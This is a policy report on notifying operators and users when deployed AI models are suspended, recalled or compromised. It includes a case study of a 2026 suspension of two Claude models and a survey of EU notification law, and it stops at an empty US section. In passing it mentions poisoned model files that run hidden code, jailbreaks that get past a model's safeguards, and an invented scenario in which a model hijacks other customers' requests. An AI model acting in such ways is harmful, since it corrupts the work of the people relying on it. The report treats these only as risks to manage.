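# Notifying users and operators when a deployed AI system is suspended, recalled or found compromised

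## What counts as a suspension, a recall or a compromise, and what a notice is for

A notice about an AI system tells people or software that the system has been suspended, recalled, retired or compromised by an attacker, and what to do next. The sender is usually the provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system and makes it available. Recipients range from a bank that has built the system into its fraud checks to a student who uses a chatbot. Other industries have sent similar notices for decades, about faulty cars, leaked passwords and approaching storms, and researchers have measured how people responded. Few have studied notices about AI systems, so most of the evidence on what works comes from those other fields.

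### The terms

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines "recall" and "withdrawal". According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a recall is any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it, once deployers (organisations that use AI in their work) have it. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Another edition of the text, also titled *Article 3*, marks the 2026 amendments and has the same wording for both terms.

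A withdrawal protects people who do not have the system yet, while a recall concerns those who do. It is a withdrawal when a site that hosts downloadable models takes one down, since nobody new can get the model there but existing copies keep running. It is a recall when a software company has every hospital disable its scan-reading tool after finding that the tool misses tumours.

Suspending a system means switching it off for a time, with a return possible. The Act uses the verb, but its list of definitions has no entry for suspension. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, quotes Article 26(5), which requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups,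 defines suspending a model as temporarily prohibiting all use of it so that someone can fix it. A system can also be suspended for reasons other than repair. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling two Claude models for all customers because of a government order.

On a plain reading of the Act, temporarily switching off a system that deployers already use is also a recall, because the definition doesn't specify how long the disabling must last. Whoever gets the notice still needs to know whether the shutdown is temporary, so they can decide whether to wait or look for a replacement.

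A retirement is the planned end of a model, announced in advance. A provider might give developers six months' warning that an old version will stop working, and name its successor. (Partnership on AI uses "retire" more broadly, for any permanent removal.) A compromise is the state a system is in after an attacker has altered it, or gained access to it or its data, so that nobody can trust it any longer. For example, an attacker might upload a copy of a popular language model with hidden code in the file that runs on the computer of anyone who loads it. A compromise often leads to a decision to suspend or recall the system, but it can also go unnoticed by the provider for some time while the system answers normally.

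### Who stands in the chain

Suppose a city uses AI to sort housing applications. A provider trains the model, and a cloud company resells access to it alongside its own services. A software firm builds a sorting tool on the model and sells it to the city, where a case officer uses it. An applicant whose file is ranked at the bottom doesn't use the tool and may not know that a model processed the file.

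In this report, an operator is an organisation that runs an AI system in its own product or work, so the software firm and the city are both operators. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors. It would call the city a deployer and the software firm a "downstream provider". A private person using a chatbot at home is none of these, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

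The provider and the cloud company each tend to have contact details only for their own paying customers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for pulling back AI models after release, that paying users are easier to identify than the users of applications built on the model. To reach the case officer, the provider will probably have to go through at least two other organisations.

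People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it are the easiest to overlook when notices are sent. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, recounts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent benefit claims, with dual nationality among its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and it often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. A notice to the algorithm's users would not have reached those families, and switching it off did not return their money. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments.

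### What the notice has to achieve

What a notice is for depends on where the system runs and on what has happened to it.

A hosted model runs on the computers of the provider or a cloud company, which can switch it off without anyone reading a notice. The notice exists to prevent secondary harm, most obviously broken work. After the June 2026 suspension, the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look beyond their employees' logins to the internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that call a model automatically. It also suggested checking aliases, which are labels that stand in for a particular model and can be pointed at a different one. An operator may well not know that it depends on the model that was switched off.

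A second kind of harm is harder to spot because nothing visibly breaks. Many operators have a fallback, either another model or a manual procedure, for when the first system is off. If the software switches to another model automatically, answers keep arriving, and staff keep trusting instructions and thresholds tuned for the old one. Sometimes the substitute fails outright. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which makes longer prompts invalid. More often, presumably, the substitute just behaves a bit differently, and only a notice would prompt anyone to check.

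Frimpong argues that a model's risk scores and classifications flow back into an organisation's databases as if they were accurate, and go on distorting decisions after the model has been withdrawn. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as he partly concedes. One of his two cases is an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, no one has published an account of what happened to hiring there afterwards, and Frimpong treats any lasting influence as inference. How much past output matters also depends on why the model was switched off. If it misread scans, someone has to read them again, whereas the past work of a model switched off because of an export order is probably sound.

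A provider cannot switch off a model once people have downloaded its weights, the files that make up a trained model and that anyone can copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one can roll back all the copies once the weights are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual downloaders, but developers cannot guarantee that people who already have it will adopt a fix. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which takes the perspective of companies that release such models, similarly concludes that if a developer decides after release that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. For copies already downloaded, the provider can only issue a notice, which is a weak measure because the provider has no list of who holds them.

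In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, with over 21,000 mentions across more than 5,000 code repositories. One flagged model, a small classifier of emotional tone with over 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories. Developers had trained 24 further models from it, and 82 public applications used it.

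This is good evidence that many unsafe copies stay in circulation after a public flag, but it reveals little about why. The study counts names in code, so it cannot distinguish developers who never saw the flag from those who saw it and carried on. It also doesn't count projects that dropped a model after the warning, so 22.1% is not a failure rate. The search did not cover private code.

A compromised system, hosted or downloaded, requires the most work from the recipient of a notice, because stopping use is not enough. If loading a poisoned model file ran an attacker's code, deleting the file does not undo what that code did, such as stealing passwords. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, divides the response between operators and providers. Operators may need to contain compromised integrations, disable the affected applications and coordinate with the provider. Providers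 may need to revoke access while they retrain the model or return to an earlier version they know is safe. The agenda presents playbooks for this work as something organisations could still develop, so a notice about a compromise often has to include instructions that the recipient's own plans lack.

### From sent to acted on

In each of these cases the notice does its job only if the recipient ends up doing something. Between sending and doing lie several steps, and a notice can fail at any of them. The message has to arrive. Somebody has to notice it among everything else that arrived, then understand it, then act. If each step has a success rate among those who got through the one before, the share of recipients who act is the product:

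share acting = delivered × noticed × understood × acted on

As an invented example, suppose 95% of notices arrive, recipients notice half of those, 80% of the people who notice one understand what it asks, and 60% of those who understand do it. Then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.228, so only about 23% of intended recipients act, even though each of the four rates looks tolerable alone.

With these figures, perfect delivery would raise the product only from 23% to 24%, while getting every recipient to notice the message would double it to about 46%. Proof that 95% of the emails arrived is therefore weak evidence that the notice worked.

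Fewer users act on a notice when the provider can reach them only through operators, because operators may not pass it on. If the same invented rates apply to both links, about 5% of users act (0.228 × 0.228). This calculation treats all recipients as equal, but one operator with a million users matters more than a thousand hobbyists. A provider that reaches the large operator first may prevent most of the harm even if the overall response rate is low.

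If the model was hosted, the other 77% are left with broken or unchecked work. If they downloaded the weights, they are still running the model. After a compromise, the attacker may still have access.

### What early governance work said about telling customers

O'Brien and colleagues, writing at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in September 2023, found very little public work on what a developer should do once a released model turns out to be dangerous. They borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents and proposed four stages:

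1. Preparation: working out what could go wrong, setting the thresholds that trigger a response, deciding who has authority to act, and agreeing fallbacks with customers.
2. Monitoring and analysis: watching the model in use and investigating alarms.
3. Execution: alerting authorities and industry partners, restricting the model, and moving critical customers to their fallbacks.
4. Recovery and follow-up: repairing the model or deciding against its return, compensating customers, and learning from the failure.

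The restrictions, which they call deployment corrections, range from blocking particular users to shutting the model down completely. In between are limits on how often people can use the model, on its features and on its permitted uses. The precedents they could cite were small. OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and had taken a tool for detecting machine-written text offline because of its low accuracy. Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica three days, too short a time for much to depend on either.

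The framework has one substantive paragraph on the notice itself. It suggests that developers sort their customers into individual subscribers, commercial users and safety-critical users, such as makers of mental health apps, and contact the safety-critical users first with an explanation and the options for replacement. For individual subscribers, a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough. A footnote cites the US rules on recall notices as a possible model for form and content. The paper is inconsistent about when to tell customers, since its summary places this step under execution and the detailed text places it under recovery and follow-up.

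One of its invented scenarios shows how that ordering can harm customers. A model hijacks other customers' requests, and for several hours overnight a sizeable share of the answers they receive are unrelated to what they asked. The security team shuts the model down and alerts government contacts and computing suppliers. Affected customers get an automated mailing afterwards, but it is unclear from the scenario whether the mailing identifies which answers to discard.

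The framework excludes open-source models, for which its restrictions are largely unenforceable, so it does not cover the case where a notice matters most. Its closing list of research questions covers authority, thresholds, monitoring, competition and law, but not how to word a notice or how to find out whether anyone read it.

Other governance documents are just as brief, and several direct notices to parties other than users and operators. Partnership on AI tells providers to notify "partners" of significant incidents but gives no further detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes the chipmaker NVIDIA's plan to withdraw or roll back a misused model and, in severe cases, to warn other developers through its security bulletin. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes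 a 24-hour deadline for reporting to a government agency, using a form with space for what happened, its effects and the countermeasures so far.

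## How the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models was announced

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer. Within hours it had to explain this to everyone from software firms to people trying out a chatbot, a task these documents barely discuss. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, was open only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had been on general release only since 9 June, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. Suspending an older model would probably have disrupted more work.

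According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government said that Fable 5's safeguards had a serious hole and that it imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, gave attackers nothing they could not get from other public models, and did not justify a recall.

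### The afternoon and evening of 12 June

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government phoned at 1pm Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) also reports a 90-minute deadline, citing someone close to Anthropic. An official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours that day, so the accounts differ on how much warning the company had.

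The written directive arrived at 5:21pm, by Anthropic's account. It required the company to get government approval before offering either model to users abroad or to foreign nationals anywhere, under threat of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

The surviving copies of the evening's notices mix time zones, so their times have to be compared carefully. IsDown, a service that tracks other companies' status pages, copied Anthropic's status entry as *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), stamped 12:50 AM on 13 June with no time zone. IsDown's overview page for Anthropic (2026) lists the same entry at 00:50 UTC, which is 8:50pm Eastern on 12 June. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) gives 1:26 AM as the time of the notice from Amazon Web Services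 (AWS), the cloud business that resells Claude. That is 9:26pm Eastern if the tracker uses UTC throughout.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the best record of the shutdown itself in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute until it failed.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00pm | Government gives Anthropic 90 minutes by telephone (company source) |
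| 5:21pm | Written directive arrives |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts the status entry |
| 9:01pm | Anthropic's statement is online, and Fable 5 still answers |
| 9:26pm | AWS posts its notice |
| 9:59pm | Fable 5 stops answering the script |
| 10:03pm | Anthropic posts a status entry about errors on Claude Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic posted its status entry 3 hours and 29 minutes after the directive and nearly eight hours after the telephone call. It is debatable whether a warning that afternoon would have helped customers, because the company was still trying to change officials' minds and operators might have replaced a model that then stayed available.

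The status entry's title described access as already suspended ("We've suspended access"), but Fable 5 kept answering Willison's script for another 69 minutes. An attentive operator could have used that time to finish running jobs or change models. But operators could not have known they had it, because neither the entry nor the statement gave a cut-off time.

Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 as the replacement and reported faults in it four minutes after the cut-off. A rush of redirected work could have caused the faults, but the timing may also be a coincidence, since the tracker lists errors on Opus 4.8 on three other days in the previous two weeks. Operators who switched at once may have run into a second fault.

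### What each text asked the reader to do

Most of Anthropic's statement, which is more than 700 words long, is the company's case against the order, including eight points about Fable 5's safeguards. In it, Anthropic told customers that both models would become unavailable, that its other models would keep working, and that it was sorry and wanted to restore access. The statement does not give instructions, mention Opus 4.8 or any other replacement, or explain what would happen to jobs in progress.

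The announcement also did not fully explain why an order about foreign nationals applied to American customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained 18 days later that the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

The status entry, AWS's notice and the error message all directed customers to this page for details, so a developer with a broken product who followed any of those links found the company's side of a policy dispute. A company contesting a government order does have good reason to publish its arguments, and the page's readers included journalists and officials.

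Anthropic also changed the text of the page without marking a correction. In Willison's copy from that night, the company says it is reviewing "the report", while in the later text it says it is reviewing a report that it believes to be the basis of the directive. Anthropic also promised more details within 24 hours, but a copy of the page from September still carries that promise and has no update.

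Anthropic's short post on X, which Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reproduces in full, is a better notice. It leaves out the argument and keeps the order, the shutdown for all customers, the assurance about other models, the apology and the hope of restoring access. It still contains no instructions for readers.

The status entry was even shorter, with only a title and one line inviting readers to learn more, which linked to the statement. IsDown's copy shows the grade "Minor" and the stage "Monitoring", and lists the Claude website and the programming interface (API) as affected. It does not list Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, although Willison had been using Fable 5 there that evening.

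The ClaudeDevs post, aimed at developers, was the most practical of Anthropic's announcements. It explained that new sessions would move to another model and that running sessions would end with an error, and it asked developers to update their integrations. Operators need those facts to judge what will break and what will continue on a different model. The post's timing is uncertain because it is marked 6:12 PM with no time zone. If that is Pacific time, which Anthropic's San Francisco staff use, the post went out at 9:12 PM Eastern, which fits the other events that evening. If it is Eastern time, the post preceded the status entry by more than two and a half hours.

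AWS said in a three-sentence notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, and that customers could keep using every other model, including Opus 4.8, "in full confidence". It referred readers to Anthropic's statement for details. AWS named a usable alternative, which Anthropic's statement had not done, but did not advise customers to switch to it or to test it first. IsDown lists the notice under "N. Virginia", which is only one of AWS's regions, despite the words "all regions". An operator who watches only for faults in another region could have missed it.

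The plainest instruction that night came in an error message. From 9:59pm, Willison's requests returned "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8", followed by the link. The message reached exactly the software that was still calling the model, when the information became useful. But it could not help anyone prepare, and a person would see it only if the operator's software displayed or logged it.

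Smaller resellers wrote their own versions, and these did not agree. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests to many providers' models. Its notice, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, cites the government directive and says, "We do not know if or when access to the model will be restored." That is less comforting than Anthropic's "as soon as possible", but more useful to someone deciding whether to wait.

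LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* attributes the suspension to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic" and does not mention the government in its opening explanation. A customer could take this to mean a commercial dispute or a rule violation. The announcement describes the suspension as temporary, but the error returned by LLM Gateway's software described the model as "deactivated and no longer available". The error used code 410, which in web standards means that something is permanently gone, whereas Anthropic's API used 404, which means that the server cannot find it. Someone reading the announcement might wait for the model to return, while a program following the standard would stop using it.

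### How operators and users took it

The evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from people who write about technology, who probably heard sooner than most. The Associated Press published a story at 10:29pm, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anyone asleep or away from the news could still miss it. The Canadian blogger geekorthodox writes in *Fable 5 Access Suspended* that he woke up the next morning to find the model gone. He had been trying it out on a game, so hearing late did him little harm.

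An operator with an automated process had more to lose. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a software development workflow that the suspension "stopped in its tracks". Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were available, but they had been much less accurate at the same work. The article concludes that critical workflows need a router, software that switches to a fallback model automatically. It also notes that a router has no adequate fallback if only one model does the job well enough. Following Anthropic's advice to use Opus 4.8 would have given this operator responses again, but not the same quality of results.

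Reports of more serious effects give little detail. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Carns was making a point about national dependence on foreign technology, and Nolan does not describe what any hospital used the model for or what happened when it was suspended.

Trackers that copy status pages presented the suspension as a breakdown. IsDown put it under the heading "Outage in Claude" and gave it one line in an overview of almost 50 incidents from a 30-day period, nearly all of them temporary faults. An entry from three days earlier described an actual fault, in which Fable 5 was missing from a menu in Claude Code. Another tracker, Pingoru, ranks the suspension on its page *Is Anthropic down?* as the longest incident of the past year, at 19 days, compared with a typical duration of five hours.

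An engineer who knew of the event only through such a tracker would reasonably have assumed it was an ordinary outage and waited. The "Monitoring" label made that reading more likely, because companies normally use it after applying a fix, while they check whether it holds. In this case there was no fix, and the useful response was to switch models.

Lawyers also worried about whether customers had duties of their own under the order, which Anthropic's statement did not address. The National Law Review article warned that a company might itself be exporting a model if its systems let foreign employees or contractors use it, even indirectly. This had little practical effect while the models were off for everyone, but it became a practical concern once some organisations regained access.

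### The partial and full return

Mythos 5 was the first of the two models to return, but only for some organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide the model to organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* adds that the permission covered those organisations' foreign employees.

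The public learned of the partial return from journalists who had seen a letter addressed to the company. Access depended on whether an organisation was on a list, which the articles described too generally for employees to tell whether their own organisation was included. *Redeploying Fable 5*, which Anthropic published four days later, mentions only "a set of US organizations".

Anthropic first announced the full return on 30 June in another post on X, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. The company wrote that the government had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* included details that the June statement had lacked. It gave the date, 1 July, and named the products on which Fable 5 would reappear. It also explained that access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft would follow later, and listed which subscriptions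 included the model and on what terms.

According to a footnote, users with standard Enterprise seats would have no access unless their organisation had enabled usage credits, which are paid for on top of the subscription. An administrator who read only the main text might have told staff that the model was back and then had to work out why they couldn't use it.

Fable 5 also returned with a stricter filter, which Anthropic warned would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the filter blocked a request, Fable 5 would notify the user and pass the request to Opus 4.8. This was arguably the most important item in the notice for operators, because a process that had worked on 11 June could now get some of its answers from a different model. Anthropic mentions it well into a long post that is mostly about safeguards and relations with the government.

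On 1 July Anthropic added a line at the top announcing that access to both models was restored. This overstated the access restored to Mythos 5, because the text below still described talks with the government about readmitting other domestic and international partners.

### The false signal of 17 July

Sixteen days after the return, subscribers found that Fable 5 had disappeared from Claude Code. Selecting it produced a message that "usage credits are required", due to an error in Anthropic's systems. Banerjee, in *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?*, reports more than 400 complaints at the peak on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of faults.

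Users had good reason to believe the message and to conclude that the company had pulled the model again. Under the return notice, subscriptions would include Fable 5 only until 7 July, and users would need credits after that. According to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), Anthropic then extended the period to 12 July after complaints, and further extensions followed. By 17 July, subscribers had been expecting this message for ten days.

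Pingoru's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's status updates, which are more helpful than the June entry. At 2:32pm Eastern, Anthropic said only that it was investigating. Four minutes later it confirmed that users could not select Fable 5. At 2:48pm it announced a fix, called the demand for credits "erroneous" and advised people to relaunch the application if access did not return. It closed the incident at 3:43pm, confirming that Fable 5 was available without credits.

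The most important word in the status page notice was "erroneous", because it made clear that the message inside the product came from a fault, not a decision. Only people who checked the status page or read the notice quoted in the news saw that word, and the status page itself failed in August 2026. The product showed nothing to contradict the false message.

Pingoru's copy rates this 71-minute billing fault "major" and lists four affected components, including Claude Code. Another tracker listed the 19-day suspension as "Minor", with two affected components. The difference in ratings may come partly from how each tracker labels incidents. Even so, an operator who gets alerts only for major incidents could have been warned about the billing fault but not the suspension.

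Anthropic settled the terms a few days later. According to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026), the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans would include Fable 5. Pro and Team Standard subscribers would get a one-time credit of $100 and then pay for the model with usage credits. The message that had been false on 17 July was now correct for Pro and Team Standard subscribers.

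## Who must be told, and under which laws

No AI-specific law in the EU or the United States required Anthropic to tell its customers about the June suspension. Laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report to governments, and the EU's main duty to inform operators does not take effect until December 2027. Users have a stronger claim to be notified when an attacker steals their data or a product could injure them, because older laws cover those events whether or not AI is involved.

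### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties to inform operators cover only high-risk systems. These are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and systems that affect safety in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 20* page), a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors (companies that resell the system) and, "where applicable", deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also tell the market surveillance authorities (national product regulators) what is wrong and what action the provider has taken.

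Article 20 sets no minimum content or separate deadline for the message to deployers, although "immediately" applies to the repair or recall itself. A one-line email announcing a recall would arguably be enough. The article does not require providers to tell users, or to tell operators about a suspension unrelated to a breach of the Act, such as one caused by an export order like the one in June.

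Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, includes Article 26(5) on operators. An operator must suspend a system that seems to present a risk and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, before anyone else. This could work well with Article 20, because when one hospital reports a fault, the provider then has to inform all the others.

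The notification rules are weakest for distributors. Under Article 24, a distributor that learns of a breach must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that someone else does. The distributor has no explicit duty to forward the provider's message to its own customers, even though the provider may have no contact details for them.

A contract can close some of these gaps. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components, covering the information the provider needs to comply. They could use it to require prompt notice of a suspension. The article exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

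### When those duties begin

Articles 20, 24, 25 and 26 do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and the appointment of national authorities were late.

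Many systems will stay exempt even after those dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) extends this exemption to later copies of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell an unchanged tool to a new private customer in 2029 and owe that customer no notice under Article 20. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

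### Duties to tell authorities

Reporting to governments has firmer deadlines, and several of these duties already apply.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Start date unclear |
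| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office | Applies since August 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
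| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Significant incident at an organisation in a covered sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | National response team or regulator | Applies through national laws |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Applies since 2018 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour case | Applies since January 2026 |
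| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | State authorities | Begins 1 January 2027 |

Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates of 2027 and 2028 in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The amendment's wording supports the earlier date, because it postponed only three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on today. Regulators will probably act on the later dates.

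The European Commission (2025) treats Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately from its draft guidance on Article 73. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models and is already in force, so it is the provision most likely to apply to a company like Anthropic. It requires a report to the AI Office but does not require the company to notify customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, sets the most detailed reporting schedule. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer reports once, through a single platform, and the national response team that receives the report shares it with its counterparts in other affected countries. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour report for an incident. The clock starts once the manufacturer, after an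 initial assessment, is reasonably certain that there is an attack or a severe incident, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

Regulators can also start the process themselves. Under Article 79, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a national authority that finds a risky AI system in breach of the Act must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The authority must inform the European Commission and other member states if the problem crosses borders. The procedure includes no step for informing users. But the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, lets authorities order a company to alert end users at risk, so users may get a notice this way but cannot count on one. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office the same powers over most providers that build both a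 model and the product based on it.

### Duties to tell users and operators that already apply

The Cyber Resilience Act has the most useful of these duties for AI. Article 14(8) (Prighter, *Reporting obligations of manufacturers*) requires a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident to inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The notice must include steps users can take to limit the damage, where necessary, and should be machine-readable where appropriate. If the manufacturer does not inform users in time, the national response teams may do so.

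Article 14(8) does not guarantee that users will be told within 24 hours. It refers only to informing them "in a timely manner". A manufacturer's 72-hour report must include steps users can take to protect themselves, so officials could receive that advice before users do.

Article 34 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for personal data to tell the people concerned without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. The organisation must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what it is doing about them and whom to contact. It can skip individual notices if the data was unreadable, for example because of encryption, or if later measures have removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

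The GDPR also has a two-step notification process that the AI Act lacks. A company that processes data for another organisation must report a breach to that organisation, which must then decide whether to tell the individuals affected. If attackers stole chat logs from a model provider that was processing them for a bank, the provider would have to tell the bank, and the bank would have to tell its customers if the risk to them was high.

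NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, covers energy, health, cloud computing and others. Article 23 requires covered organisations to notify the recipients of their services, where appropriate, of significant incidents likely to disrupt those services. They must also tell recipients who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do in response. AI development is not a separate sector under NIS2, so coverage depends on what else the company does. A cloud company that resells models is more likely to be covered than a small firm that only trains them. The European Commission has proposed changes to both the GDPR and NIS2, but lawmakers were still negotiating them after the AI Act amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

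The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, imposes the strongest duty to notify individuals. When a company recalls a consumer product or issues a safety warning, Article 35 requires it to use the customer data it holds to notify every affected consumer it can identify, directly and without undue delay. If it can't reach everyone, it must publish the recall or warning as widely as possible, for example on its website, on social media and in shops. Article 36 specifies what a recall notice must contain. The regulation concerns dangers to health and safety, so it would rarely cover an AI system that is biased or suddenly unavailable.

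Consumer contract law may fill part of that gap. Under Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content, a trader that changes a continuing digital service in a way that significantly harms the consumer's use of it must explain the change reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can then usually cancel within 30 days. Removing the best model from a chatbot subscription could plausibly count as such a change. The rule suits planned retirements better than emergencies, because a provider that must switch a model off the same evening cannot give reasonable advance notice. It protects only consumers, so business customers have to rely on their contracts.

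### Chatbots, downloaded models and products

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted chatbot depends largely on how people reach it. The Act covers apps as standalone software, according to guidance quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. A service that exists only as a website is generally outside it. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security consultancy Schutzwerk, lists three conditions for treating a remote service as part of a product: the service processes data at a distance, the product would lose one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development.

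A provider's own chat app seems to meet all three conditions, because the app can't answer without the provider's model. If an attacker tampered with the model, the provider would probably have to tell the app's users. When an operator builds an app on another company's model, the third condition looks doubtful because the operator did not develop the model. Users of the operator's app could therefore have different rights to a notice than users of the provider's app, even if both apps use the same compromised model.

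It is also unsettled whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, counts as a vulnerability in the product. If jailbreaks count, providers would have to report and notify very often, because people keep finding new ones. If they don't, the law would not cover the weakness behind the June suspension, even though the US government thought it serious enough to justify restricting the models.

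Someone who downloads model weights has the weakest claim to a notice. Article 20 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, not a bare model file. The Cyber Resilience Act largely exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and hosting files does not by itself make a site a seller. That Act also defines software as computer code, while weights are mostly numbers, so it isn't clear that weights alone count. Its definition of a severe incident includes introducing malicious code into a user's systems, which fits a poisoned model file well, but someone who downloaded the file for free may still have no company that owes them a warning. A company that builds the file into a product and sells it has to warn its own customers.

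AI inside a physical product has the best coverage. For example, if a talking toy that runs on a language model gives a child dangerous instructions and the maker recalls it, the product safety rules require direct notice to identifiable buyers. If attackers take control of the toy's microphone, the Cyber Resilience Act applies. From August 2028, AI Act duties would also apply if the AI makes the toy a high-risk system. None of these laws would require a notice if the toy stopped talking because the maker's model supplier switched off the model, although the buyer might have a contract claim.

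### The United States

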